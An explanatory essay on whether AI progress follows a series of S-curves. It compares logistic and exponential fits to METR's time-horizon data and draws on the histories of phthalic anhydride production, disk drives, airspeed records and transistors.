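# Whether AI progress follows a series of S-curves, and whether the plateaus in language models and humanoid robots are real

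## What an S-curve is and what counts as a plateau

An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Forecasters use it to describe how technologies improve and spread. In debates about artificial intelligence, people use it to support two different predictions. The first is that AI's period of fast progress is over and it will soon level off, because all fast growth eventually does. The second is that a new method will take over each time an old one levels off, so progress will continue through a series of S-curves. People cite reported plateaus in large language models (programs like those behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large bodies of text) and humanoid robots as evidence for both predictions.

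A plateau is a sustained period in which a stated measure stops improving or improves much more slowly than before. The measure has to be stated because the same systems can stop improving on one measure while still improving on another at the same time.

### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s as a model of population growth:

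y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y is the quantity that grows, t is time, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. K is the ceiling, which y approaches but never reaches. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is. The date t₀ marks the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At that date the exponential term equals 1, so y is K/2.

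The S-curve in the table has a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 1 per year and an inflection point in year 6. The last column shows an exponential curve with the same starting value and growth rate.

| Year | Logistic curve | Multiple of the year before | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.71 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.69 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 4.74 | 2.64 | 4.97 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 2.51 | 13.5 |
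| 6 | 50.0 | 1.86 | 99.8 |
| 8 | 88.1 | 1.20 | 737 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 1.03 | 5,446 |
| 12 | 99.8 | 1.004 | 40,243 |

Through year 3 the two curves stay within 5% of each other, so even slightly noisy data would make them hard to tell apart. By year 6 the exponential is twice as high. This happens because the logistic curve grows at the proportional rate r(1 − y/K). While y is a small fraction of K, this rate is close to r and growth is nearly exponential. At half the ceiling the rate has fallen by half, and near the ceiling it is almost zero. Early data therefore contain very little information about K, which limits what anyone can learn by fitting a logistic curve to a trend whose proportional growth has not yet slowed.

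S-curves need not be symmetrical. The Gompertz curve, a common alternative to the logistic curve, approaches its ceiling more gradually than it rises from its floor. Its inflection point is at about 37% of the ceiling, rather than halfway up as in the logistic curve.

### Performance, adoption and test scores

Arguments about AI often slide between three quantities that can all trace an S.

One kind of S-curve tracks technical performance, meaning what a machine can do. The airspeed record is a standard example. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits, and has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since the last generation. The ceiling on a performance curve depends on the limits of the current method and on whether anyone will pay for the next method.

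Adoption is the number of people who use a technology. It grows somewhat as an epidemic does, slowly while there are few users, then fast, then slowly again when few people are left to adopt it. Its ceiling is the number of potential users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, put the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion. That number could level off while the systems are still improving, or keep growing for years after they stop improving.

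Scores on a test can level off while models keep improving, because no score can exceed 100%. According to scores published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. In August 2025, GPT-5 got 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. GSM8K scores alone would have shown a plateau over this period, because GPT-4's score had already left little room for improvement.

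Test designers cannot easily avoid this. A thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level, but almost nothing elsewhere. A thousand questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range, but with more noise. The post *a benchmark is a sensor*, on the forum LessWrong, describes this trade-off. A score also depends on both the model and the questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an example in which a system's score drops from 62% to 40% because the tasks have changed, while its ability stays the same.

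### How developers build language models, and how researchers measure them

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which usually uses the most data. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then refine the model, in part by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises the others. The reward can be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

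A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computing power per question. The boundary between reasoning models and other models is blurry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per question and written-out steps all arrived over the same few months. A jump in capabilities during that period therefore does not by itself show which change caused it.

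Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how well pretraining has taught a model to predict text. Researchers test the model on text kept out of its training data and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower score is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published internal scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely continuations, and GPT-4's to choosing among about 2.5.

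The measure has a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor is. He also notes that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their log-perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that figures from different model families are hard to compare because developers split text into pieces differently and train on different data.

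The time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs a model several times on each. It then fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

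The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a person takes to do the task, and models usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

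The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from many tests into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. The researchers fitted all the C, D and α values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because the tests overlap in the models they cover, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they never sat the same test. It also squeezes each model into a single number, although some models are plainly better at code and others at images.

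The time horizon and the ECI both use a logistic curve, which is a function of task length for the time horizon and of capability for the ECI. Using these curves doesn't require progress over time to follow an S-curve or any other particular shape.

### What a straight line means

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal amounts. On a logarithmic chart they represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year rises by the same distance every year on a logarithmic chart, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. If y = a·exp(bt), then ln y = ln a + bt, which is a line with slope b, and y doubles every 0.693/b units of time. METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth by a factor of about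 3.3 a year and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

A logistic curve is S-shaped on a linear chart but not on a logarithmic one, where it starts as a nearly straight line and bends towards the horizontal. Its slope on the logarithmic chart has fallen to half the original value when y reaches K/2. A falling slope is therefore the sign to look for, and the ceiling can't be estimated while the line is still straight.

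A straight line in an index is harder to interpret. The ECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and the scale has no maximum. A gain of ten points a year could therefore be slow or fast progress, depending on what the points correspond to. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so ten points a year would have meant a horizon that quadrupled annually. Ho and colleagues did a similar conversion on their original scale and found that the best models' steady gain of about 0.55 units a year corresponded to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long each year.

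So the same run of progress can be a straight line in the ECI, an exponential in the time horizon and an S-curve on any single test. Slopes within the ECI can still be compared, and if the slope fell by half and stayed there, that would be a plateau in the ECI. METR (2026) cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that people can hand over, partly because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take more labour to fix.

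### Four kinds of flat stretch

Some apparent plateaus are only noise. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom, or three and a half doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that is roughly two years of progress. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because their results are correlated, but two or three releases with similar horizons would still be weak evidence of a plateau.

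Where the flattening is real, the method may be near its limit. Plotting results against developers' inputs rather than time can test this. A useful measure of input is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a given level of performance needs) since a base year. The method is probably near its limit if each tenfold increase in effective compute improves results less than the one before, on several measures that still have room for improvement and at more than one developer. This finding would apply only to that method, since pretraining could level off while reinforcement learning kept improving results on other measures.

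Scores can also level off because they are near a test's maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the maximum. Nearly half of the 60 language tests they examined showed saturation. They call a test stagnated when the top models are tied well below the maximum, in which case a new method may raise scores again.

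Something similar happened on the mock AIME, where GPT-4o scored 6% in each of its May, August and November 2024 versions, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 31% in September and o1 scored 73% in December. The two conditions are hard to separate in practice. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the maximum, so their index can be high for models bunched at a low score as well as for models bunched near 100%. It helps to know how many questions have faulty answers, since those can hold the real maximum below 100%. It also helps to give the same models a harder test. If the models spread out again, the old test was limiting the scores.

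The slow early phase of a technology can look just as flat. In the table above, the logistic curve gains 1.55 points between years 0 and 2, and the same amount between years 10 and 12. The two stretches look the same on an ordinary chart, but the quantity multiplied sevenfold in the first and grew by less than 2% in the second. Ratios therefore distinguish them, if the measure is fine enough to register small successes. A robot scored only on whether it completes a whole household chore would score zero for years while its partial skills improved.

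The difference between a low level of ability and a plateau matters most for robots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, lists household work among the tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not yet do. This is equally consistent with a young technology and a stuck one. To tell which it is, we need to know how fast robots are improving and whether more data and better hardware still bring gains.

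Developers can also cause a plateau on purpose. In that case, the inputs should level off first, on a date that matches a decision, and in the last training runs before that date, each extra unit of computation should still improve the model as much as before. Public statements are useful evidence, though a company whose method had stopped producing gains would have a motive to describe the result as caution. Pachocki's post proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on log-perplexity, and not go past them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date. If developers did adopt a limit on log-perplexity, it would flatten at the agreed value whether or not more pretraining could improve it.

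## How one S-curve follows another: the record of past technologies

The idea that technologies advance through a series of S-curves comes mainly from research on business management. Richard Foster, a director of the consulting firm McKinsey, set it out in his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School checked it against the history of computer disk drives in two 1992 papers, both titled *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. Both men wanted to know when a company should give up a method it has mastered. Forecasters want to know how often a new method turns up when the old one levels off.

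### Foster on limits and changes of method

Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into it rather than against time. Early effort goes mostly into learning what works and brings little improvement. Later effort brings more, until the method nears a physical limit and further effort brings less. A course outline from MIT OpenCourseWare summarises this part of the book as a repeating pattern of learning followed by diminishing returns. The pattern repeats because engineers switch to a method with a higher limit and start learning again.

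One of Foster's examples of the slow start was the artificial heart. His chart plots recipients' survival in weeks against cumulative years of research. The University of Tokyo's *Lecture Notes Vol. 9_1 for Management Strategy* (2006) attribute the flat beginning to the trial and error that any research involves.

Work on phthalic anhydride, a chemical used to make plastics softer, shows how progress levels off at the top of an S-curve. In *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture on Foster's S-curve, Murray (2008) describes how scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other companies tried to make it more efficiently from naphthalene. Between 1940 and 1958 they put in about 100 person-years of work, and performance improved steadily. Between 1958 and 1972 they put in another 70 person-years but made only limited progress, and eventually progress with naphthalene stopped.

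Chemistry limits how much phthalic anhydride a raw material can yield. A pound of naphthalene can yield only about 1.2 pounds because it contains more carbon than the product needs, while a pound of orthoxylene can yield 1.4 pounds. Chemists could calculate both limits before either S-curve began to flatten.

But the higher ceiling was not enough to make companies switch. Murray puts orthoxylene's yield advantage at 20%, and it also cost about 20% more until the early 1960s. Then advances in oil refining made more of it available, and it caught up. The timing of the switch therefore depended on progress in a different industry, which nobody could have predicted from the naphthalene curve.

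In *Guru Built for Destruction* (2008), an interview in Consulting Magazine, Foster said that competitive leadership changes during periods of technological discontinuity, when one method replaces another. Established companies tend to keep investing in the method they know, although the same effort would achieve more on the new curve.

### Christensen's disk drives

Engineers measure progress in disk drives partly by density, which is how much data fits on a given area of the disk. Christensen tracked the average density of all the models that manufacturers worldwide introduced between 1970 and 1989. It rose by about 34% a year, or roughly 260-fold over the period. As Murray points out, these figures show no S-curve when plotted against time, and when plotted against engineering effort they show an increasing return on each unit of effort. Nearly twenty years of data gave no sign of where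 the limit on density was.

Christensen did find S-curves in individual components, such as the heads that read and write data, where thin-film heads replaced ferrite ones. But the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. IBM tended to move to new components early, while Hewlett-Packard got more out of the components it had. By Murray's account, IBM used three incremental sources of improvement for every four radical ones, while Hewlett-Packard used four incremental sources for every radical one.

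Christensen concluded that a forecast that a component was mature could cause its lack of progress rather than just reflect it, because engineers stop working on a method they expect to level off. He also found that companies that switched aggressively to new components gained no strategic advantage over companies that extended the old ones. A plateau at one company is therefore weak evidence about the method itself, unless other companies have worked just as hard on it and reached the same limit.

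His second paper dealt with changes in how the components fit together, such as the moves from 14-inch disks to 8-inch and then 5.25-inch ones. The smaller drives held less data at first, so they were worse by existing customers' standards, but they sold to makers of smaller computers, who cared more about size. In *Explaining the Attacker's Advantage*, Christensen and Rosenbloom (2014) argue that new companies had the advantage in such innovations. Performance can improve faster than established customers need, so a product that starts in a new market can later become good enough for the old one.

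The next S-curve may therefore start on a different measure from the one a forecaster is tracking. A chart of storage capacity would have shown the small drives as inferior until shortly before they took over.

### A worked example

Suppose that every method follows a logistic curve with the same growth rate r, that each ceiling is ten times the one before, and that the inflection points are a fixed time T apart. The total performance is then

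S(t) = Σ 10ⁿ / (1 + exp(−r(t − nT)))

where n numbers the methods. Method 0 has a ceiling of 1 and reaches its inflection point at time 0. Method 1 has a ceiling of 10 and reaches its inflection point at time T, and so on in both directions. Let rT = 5, which would be the case if a new method arrived every ten years and r were 0.5 a year. The last column of the table shows what happens if nobody invents a successor to method 0.

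| Time, in units of T | Full series | No successor to method 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| −0.5 | 0.185 | 0.179 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 18.5 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 68 | 1.11 |

The full series grows tenfold in every interval T and stays within about 8% of a steady exponential, even though every method in it levels off. If no method follows method 0, the total levels off at 1.11, the ceiling of method 0 plus the smaller ceilings of all the methods before it.

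The two columns stay close for a long time. With methods ten years apart, the total without a successor is only 3% lower five years before method 0's inflection point, 11% lower at the inflection point, and 44% lower five years after it. Someone who had only the totals would therefore recognize the end of the series late. They could recognize it earlier by tracking each method separately, because method 1 should already account for about a tenth of the total at method 0's inflection point.

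The long-run growth rate of the series is ln(10)/T, which does not depend on r. If methods arrived half as often, the series would grow at half the rate, however quickly each method improved. Predicting that a series will continue therefore requires predicting how soon new methods will arrive and how much higher their ceilings will be. The present method's rate of improvement is of little help in predicting either.

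A series can also contain plateaus without ending. If rT is 20 instead of 5, each method matures long before the next one gets going. The total then rises by only 7% over the middle half of each interval and grows fivefold in the last quarter.

Regular spacing is the least realistic assumption here. *The Mathematics of Growth Against Limits* (Feinstein, 2017) treats jumps from one growth curve to another as random events and applies the model to airliner performance. If new methods arrived at random, once every T on average, there would be a 14% chance of waiting more than 2T for the next one. Adding the curves together is also a modeling choice, and there are alternatives. For a speed record, only the best method counts, and one model of AI progress multiplies its S-curves.

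### How often real technologies behave this way

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance improved in irregular steps more often than along a single S-curve. It would stay the same for years and then jump. They were testing the standard view that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, follows a single S-curve, overtakes the old one once and stays ahead.

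Their account of electric lighting shows that a long plateau can be misleading. Gas-discharge lighting stopped improving and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lighting improved substantially and took the lead again. Anyone who read its S-curve in the usual way during the plateau would have concluded that it was a mature technology and that its successor had replaced it.

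Jeffrey Heninger's *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023) marks where progress visibly stopped in 11 data series, including the efficiency of tractors and the length of bridges. It counts 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average and ranged from 5 to 78 years, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average and ranged from 5 to 53 years.

Some of the plateaus followed very fast progress. Lasers raised the record for artificial light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then the record stood still for 19 years. The record for the longest bridge span did not rise for 45 years after 1937. Other pauses were short, such as the five years from 1985 when progress in optical fibre stopped.

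Going by AI Impacts' dates, progress resumed after at least 13 of the 18 plateaus. This supports the idea that one S-curve follows another, though with much longer gaps than the smooth version of that idea suggests. Three plateaus lasted to the end of the data, so their full length is unknown, and in those cases the series may have ended.

We can't infer from the survey how common plateaus are in technology generally. Heninger judged the series by eye and did no statistical analysis. He took them from a 1981 book of case studies and from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in progress, which probably favoured technologies that advance unevenly. Several of the series track records, and a record by definition stays flat until someone breaks it. Two of the 18 plateaus, both in particle accelerators, were slowdowns rather than halts.

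The causes vary too. AI Impacts suggests physical limits, exhausted designs, regulation and changes in prices. For example, cheap fuel gives farmers less reason to want an efficient tractor. Several series plateaued during the Second World War, when research moved to other priorities. Only physical limits and exhausted designs fit Foster's explanation.

Some apparent plateaus disappear when researchers correct the data. In the decade after 1996, American regulators approved fewer new drugs each year while the industry spent more on research, and commentators spoke of a productivity crisis. Murray gives reasons to doubt it. Approvals peaked in the mid-1990s partly because regulators were clearing a backlog, so the fall afterwards may have been a return to the earlier trend. Much of the growth in spending was inflation in research costs. Counts of new drugs also leave out new uses for existing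 drugs, which bring in a large share of many drugs' revenue.

### Airspeed and transistors

The airspeed record rose through several changes of method and then stopped rising. A propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939. Propellers were close to their limit by then, because drag rises sharply as the blade tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines have no propeller, and a Gloster Meteor reached 976 km/h in 1945. Jets then improved for three decades, until a Lockheed SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, which is still the record.

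*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists ramjets as the last generation of engine. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to compress incoming air. The SR-71's engines were in fact turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed. The essay attributes the halt in progress to this technology reaching its limit and a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop a better one.

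The second half of that explanation matters more, because a faster method already existed. In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h. It doesn't hold the record, because the rules require an aircraft to take off under its own power and a bomber carried the X-15 into the air. The X-15 also had fuel for only a minute or two of powered flight, and nobody needed a practical aircraft that fast badly enough to pay for one. So the rules and a lack of demand kept the record well below the speed engineers had shown to be possible.

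New methods kept arriving for transistors, the tiny switches that make up a computer chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number on a chip would keep doubling at a regular interval, now usually given as about two years. Murray's chart of Intel processors is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It runs from the 4004 of 1971, with 2,300 transistors, to a 2006 version of the Itanium 2, with about 1.7 billion. That is between 19 and 20 doublings in 35 years.

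A researcher interviewed in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* credits lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon, with whatever progress semiconductors made over 40 years. The method changed repeatedly. Early machines pressed a patterned mask against the silicon, which damaged both. Later ones held the mask slightly away from the surface, which blurred the pattern. Projection machines then used optics to cast the pattern from a distance, first by scanning across the whole wafer and then by printing one small area at a time.

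When the optics neared their limits, chipmakers turned to light with shorter wavelengths, which can print finer patterns. They went from 436 nanometres in the early 1980s to 193 nanometres in the 2000s, and in 2019 they began using 13.5 nanometres for the most advanced chips.

Clock speed, roughly the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising quickly around 2005 because faster chips produced too much heat, but the number of transistors on a chip continued to grow.

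Chipmaking and aviation each had a working successor before the old method reached its limit, but demand differed. Chipmakers could sell almost any increase in the number of transistors, so each generation of machines paid for the next, whereas few customers wanted to fly faster than the SR-71. In 1970, asking who would buy a faster aircraft might have revealed the weak demand, but extrapolating the airspeed curve would not have.

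### What would make it a prediction

A sceptic could object that the theory can't predict whether progress will stop or continue, because it can explain either outcome afterwards. It can explain the end of airspeed records as the top of the last S-curve, and the continued rise in transistor counts as the next S-curve.

The mathematics supports the objection. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* notes that a logistic curve has three free parameters, so a series of four curves has twelve. An analyst who can add a curve wherever the data bend can fit almost any upward trend.

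A stricter version of the claim that one S-curve follows another could be proved wrong. In the worked example, every method has the same growth rate, the ceilings rise by the same factor and the spacing is constant, so the model needs only five parameters however many curves there are. Fitting them to the first few methods gives a date and height for the next curve, and the prediction is wrong if that curve doesn't appear. But real technologies don't seem to be this regular. Plateaus in the series that AI Impacts examined lasted from 5 to 53 years, and a constant spacing would have failed in most of those series.

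*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested rival models on held-back data for 25 technologies in six markets. Its own model, Step And Wait, assumes that performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, and estimates the lengths of the waits and the sizes of the jumps. The paper compared it with Moore's law, Kryder's law (a similar rule for disk storage) and smooth growth curves such as the Gompertz. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional methods, and neither law held across markets. A forecast of smooth progress from one method to the next therefore has to predict better than a model in which progress regularly stops.

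Knowledge of the particular technology is probably more useful than any general curve. A chemist in 1958 could have predicted that producers of phthalic anhydride would switch from naphthalene to orthoxylene, which had a higher known maximum yield, when the prices of the two converged. No part of that prediction depends on the shape of the performance curve, and each part could have turned out to be false.

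*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes a similar point about airspeed. A good engineer could have worked out where ramjets reach their limit, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next method. These forecasts are separate, and anyone who expects a series to continue needs both to favor continued progress.

The same standard applies to AI. Someone who expects reasoning models to take over from pretraining as the next curve should name the measure, explain why the new ceiling is higher and give a date by which the gains should appear. A prediction of a lasting plateau should come with an explanation of what sets the ceiling and why no method now in laboratories will get past it.

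## Whether a coming plateau can be read from the data

Most forecasts of AI progress start from a trend that is still rising. If the trend is the early part of a logistic curve, a forecaster needs to know its ceiling, K, to say how much further it will rise. People argue most about METR's time horizons. Some researchers have fitted an exponential to them, and others an S-curve already past its inflection point.

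### Why early data hide the ceiling

How far a logistic curve has dropped below the exponential it started on, K·exp(r(t − t₀)), depends on how near it is to its ceiling. Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

1 / (1 + exp(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/K

so the logistic curve falls short by the fraction y/K. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% lower than the exponential. At the inflection point it is 50% lower, which puts it only one doubling behind. The gap widens quickly after that. One doubling time past the inflection point (counting in doubling times of the early growth), the exponential is 3 times as high as the logistic curve. After two doubling times it is 5 times as high, and after three it is 9 times as high.

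METR's estimate of a single model's time horizon is too imprecise to show that the model is one doubling below an exponential trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. An exponential forecast would lie above the range only if it were more than 5.5 times the estimate. A logistic curve falls that far below its early exponential trend a little over two doubling times after its inflection point, which would be almost nine months if horizons had been doubling every four months. Results from several models would shorten that wait but not eliminate it.

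Even errors of a few percent can make an estimate of the ceiling, K, badly wrong. Three equally spaced readings determine a logistic curve exactly. The table below uses the example from the first section, with a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point in year 6. In each set of readings, the first two are exact and the last is slightly wrong.

| Error in the last reading | Ceiling calculated from years 1, 2 and 3 | Ceiling calculated from years 6, 7 and 8 |
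|---|---|---|
| −5% | 27 | 88 |
| −1% | 65 | 97 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| +1% | 210 | 103 |
| +2% | none | 106 |
| +5% | none | 119 |

With the early readings, an error of 5% in one direction lowers the estimated ceiling by almost three-quarters. An error of 2% in the other direction leaves no ceiling, because the readings then rise faster than an exponential. The same errors after the inflection point have little effect on the estimate. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data, saying that small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings) when all the points come from the left side of the curve.

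Early data can at least set a minimum for the ceiling, K. A logistic curve's proportional growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so if analysts could rule out that this rate had slowed by more than a quarter, they would know that the ceiling was at least four times the current level. This is weak reassurance, because a trend with a ceiling at exactly four times the current level would reach its inflection point and start to level off in 1.6 doubling times, or about six months if the early doubling time was four months.

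### METR's exponential

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers estimated each model's 50% horizon, h, on 170 tasks, treated the estimates as exact and fitted a straight line to their logarithms:

log h = β₀ + β₁d

where d is the model's release date. The slope, β₁, gave the doubling time of about seven months.

The line had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in log h, but this is weak evidence that growth has not begun to slow. Because the horizons span about twelve doublings, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to more than two hours for GPT-5, R² would have dropped by less than 0.01 if the newest model had fallen one doubling below the line, as it would at the inflection point of a logistic curve.

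METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In an appendix, the researchers also discussed a logistic curve and put its inflection point far in the future. They predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

METR calls these measurements Time Horizon 1.0. In January 2026 it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a larger set of tasks. It did not retest models from before 2023, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones for later models (METR, 2026). The combined series had the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days, but its points fit a straight line slightly less closely.

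The series has grown faster since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time, which are 162 to 223 days over 2019–2025 and 107 to 161 days since 2023. The central estimate for the later period is 131 days. The horizon grew about 3.6-fold a year at the long-run rate and about 6.9-fold a year at the recent one. A logistic curve's doubling time can only lengthen, so a single logistic curve describes these figures poorly. Epoch AI compared curves on other measures and also found acceleration on three of them, mostly in programming and mathematics.

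### An S-curve through the same points

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania used METR's data to reach a different conclusion. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to the models' time horizons rather than to the logarithms of those horizons. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They interpreted the rapid progress since o1-preview in September 2024 as the steep, nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

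They also proposed a reason for the shape. Their more elaborate model treats a language model's ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

B is base ability, which comes from pretraining and from refinement other than reasoning. R is reasoning ability, which is zero for models not trained to reason. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The researchers multiply B and R rather than add them because reasoning adds a lot to a strong base model but is useless without one.

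The fitted curve for base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models appeared. The reasoning curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026, more than six months after the last model in the data. At most seven of the 15 models could reason, so very few points determine that date. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

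Theorem 3.1 in the paper explains how a product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. It concerns k technologies whose inflection points are a fixed distance α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The theorem puts bounds on f in three periods. Up to x = 0, f grows like exp(kx). Between the first and last inflection points it is roughly

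exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and after the last one it stays between 1/4 and 1.

This is because the logarithm of f is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the growth rate of f is the sum of their growth rates. Each factor adds 1 long before its inflection point and nothing long after it. The growth rate of f therefore equals the number of technologies that have not yet matured. With four technologies, it falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

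Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. The splines in the table are flexible curves made of polynomial pieces. The last column shows the square root of each mean squared error, which is a typical error for that curve. These values must be in minutes, because errors of that many hours would exceed almost every horizon in the data.

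| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The researchers say they are not trying to produce a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and their own model has more parameters than METR's. They call the comparison of errors unfair because they fitted the curves by different criteria. They also say that the multiplicative assumption needs validation and that a model with only base and reasoning ability leaves out other causes of progress.

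### What is wrong with the fit

The main problem is that the fit measures errors in minutes. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve put both models at twice their measured horizons, GPT-4 would add 16 to the sum of squared errors and GPT-5 would add almost 19,000. The single logistic curve therefore mostly fits the last few models, and six years of earlier growth have little influence on its inflection point.

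Fitting the logarithms of METR's estimates suits their errors better than fitting minutes, because the uncertainty is proportional, as the interval of 5 to 66 hours shows. An uncertainty of a factor of two amounts to a few minutes for GPT-4 and to hours for GPT-5, and fitting logarithms gives every model a similar weight. There is still a case for fitting minutes if what matters is the amount of work a model can do.

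The errors in the table also seem to reflect the fitting methods more than the shape of progress. When γ₂ is zero, the model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's, so it should fit the same data at least as well. Yet it has more than eight times the error, probably because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the outcomes of individual tasks and then measured its error in minutes.

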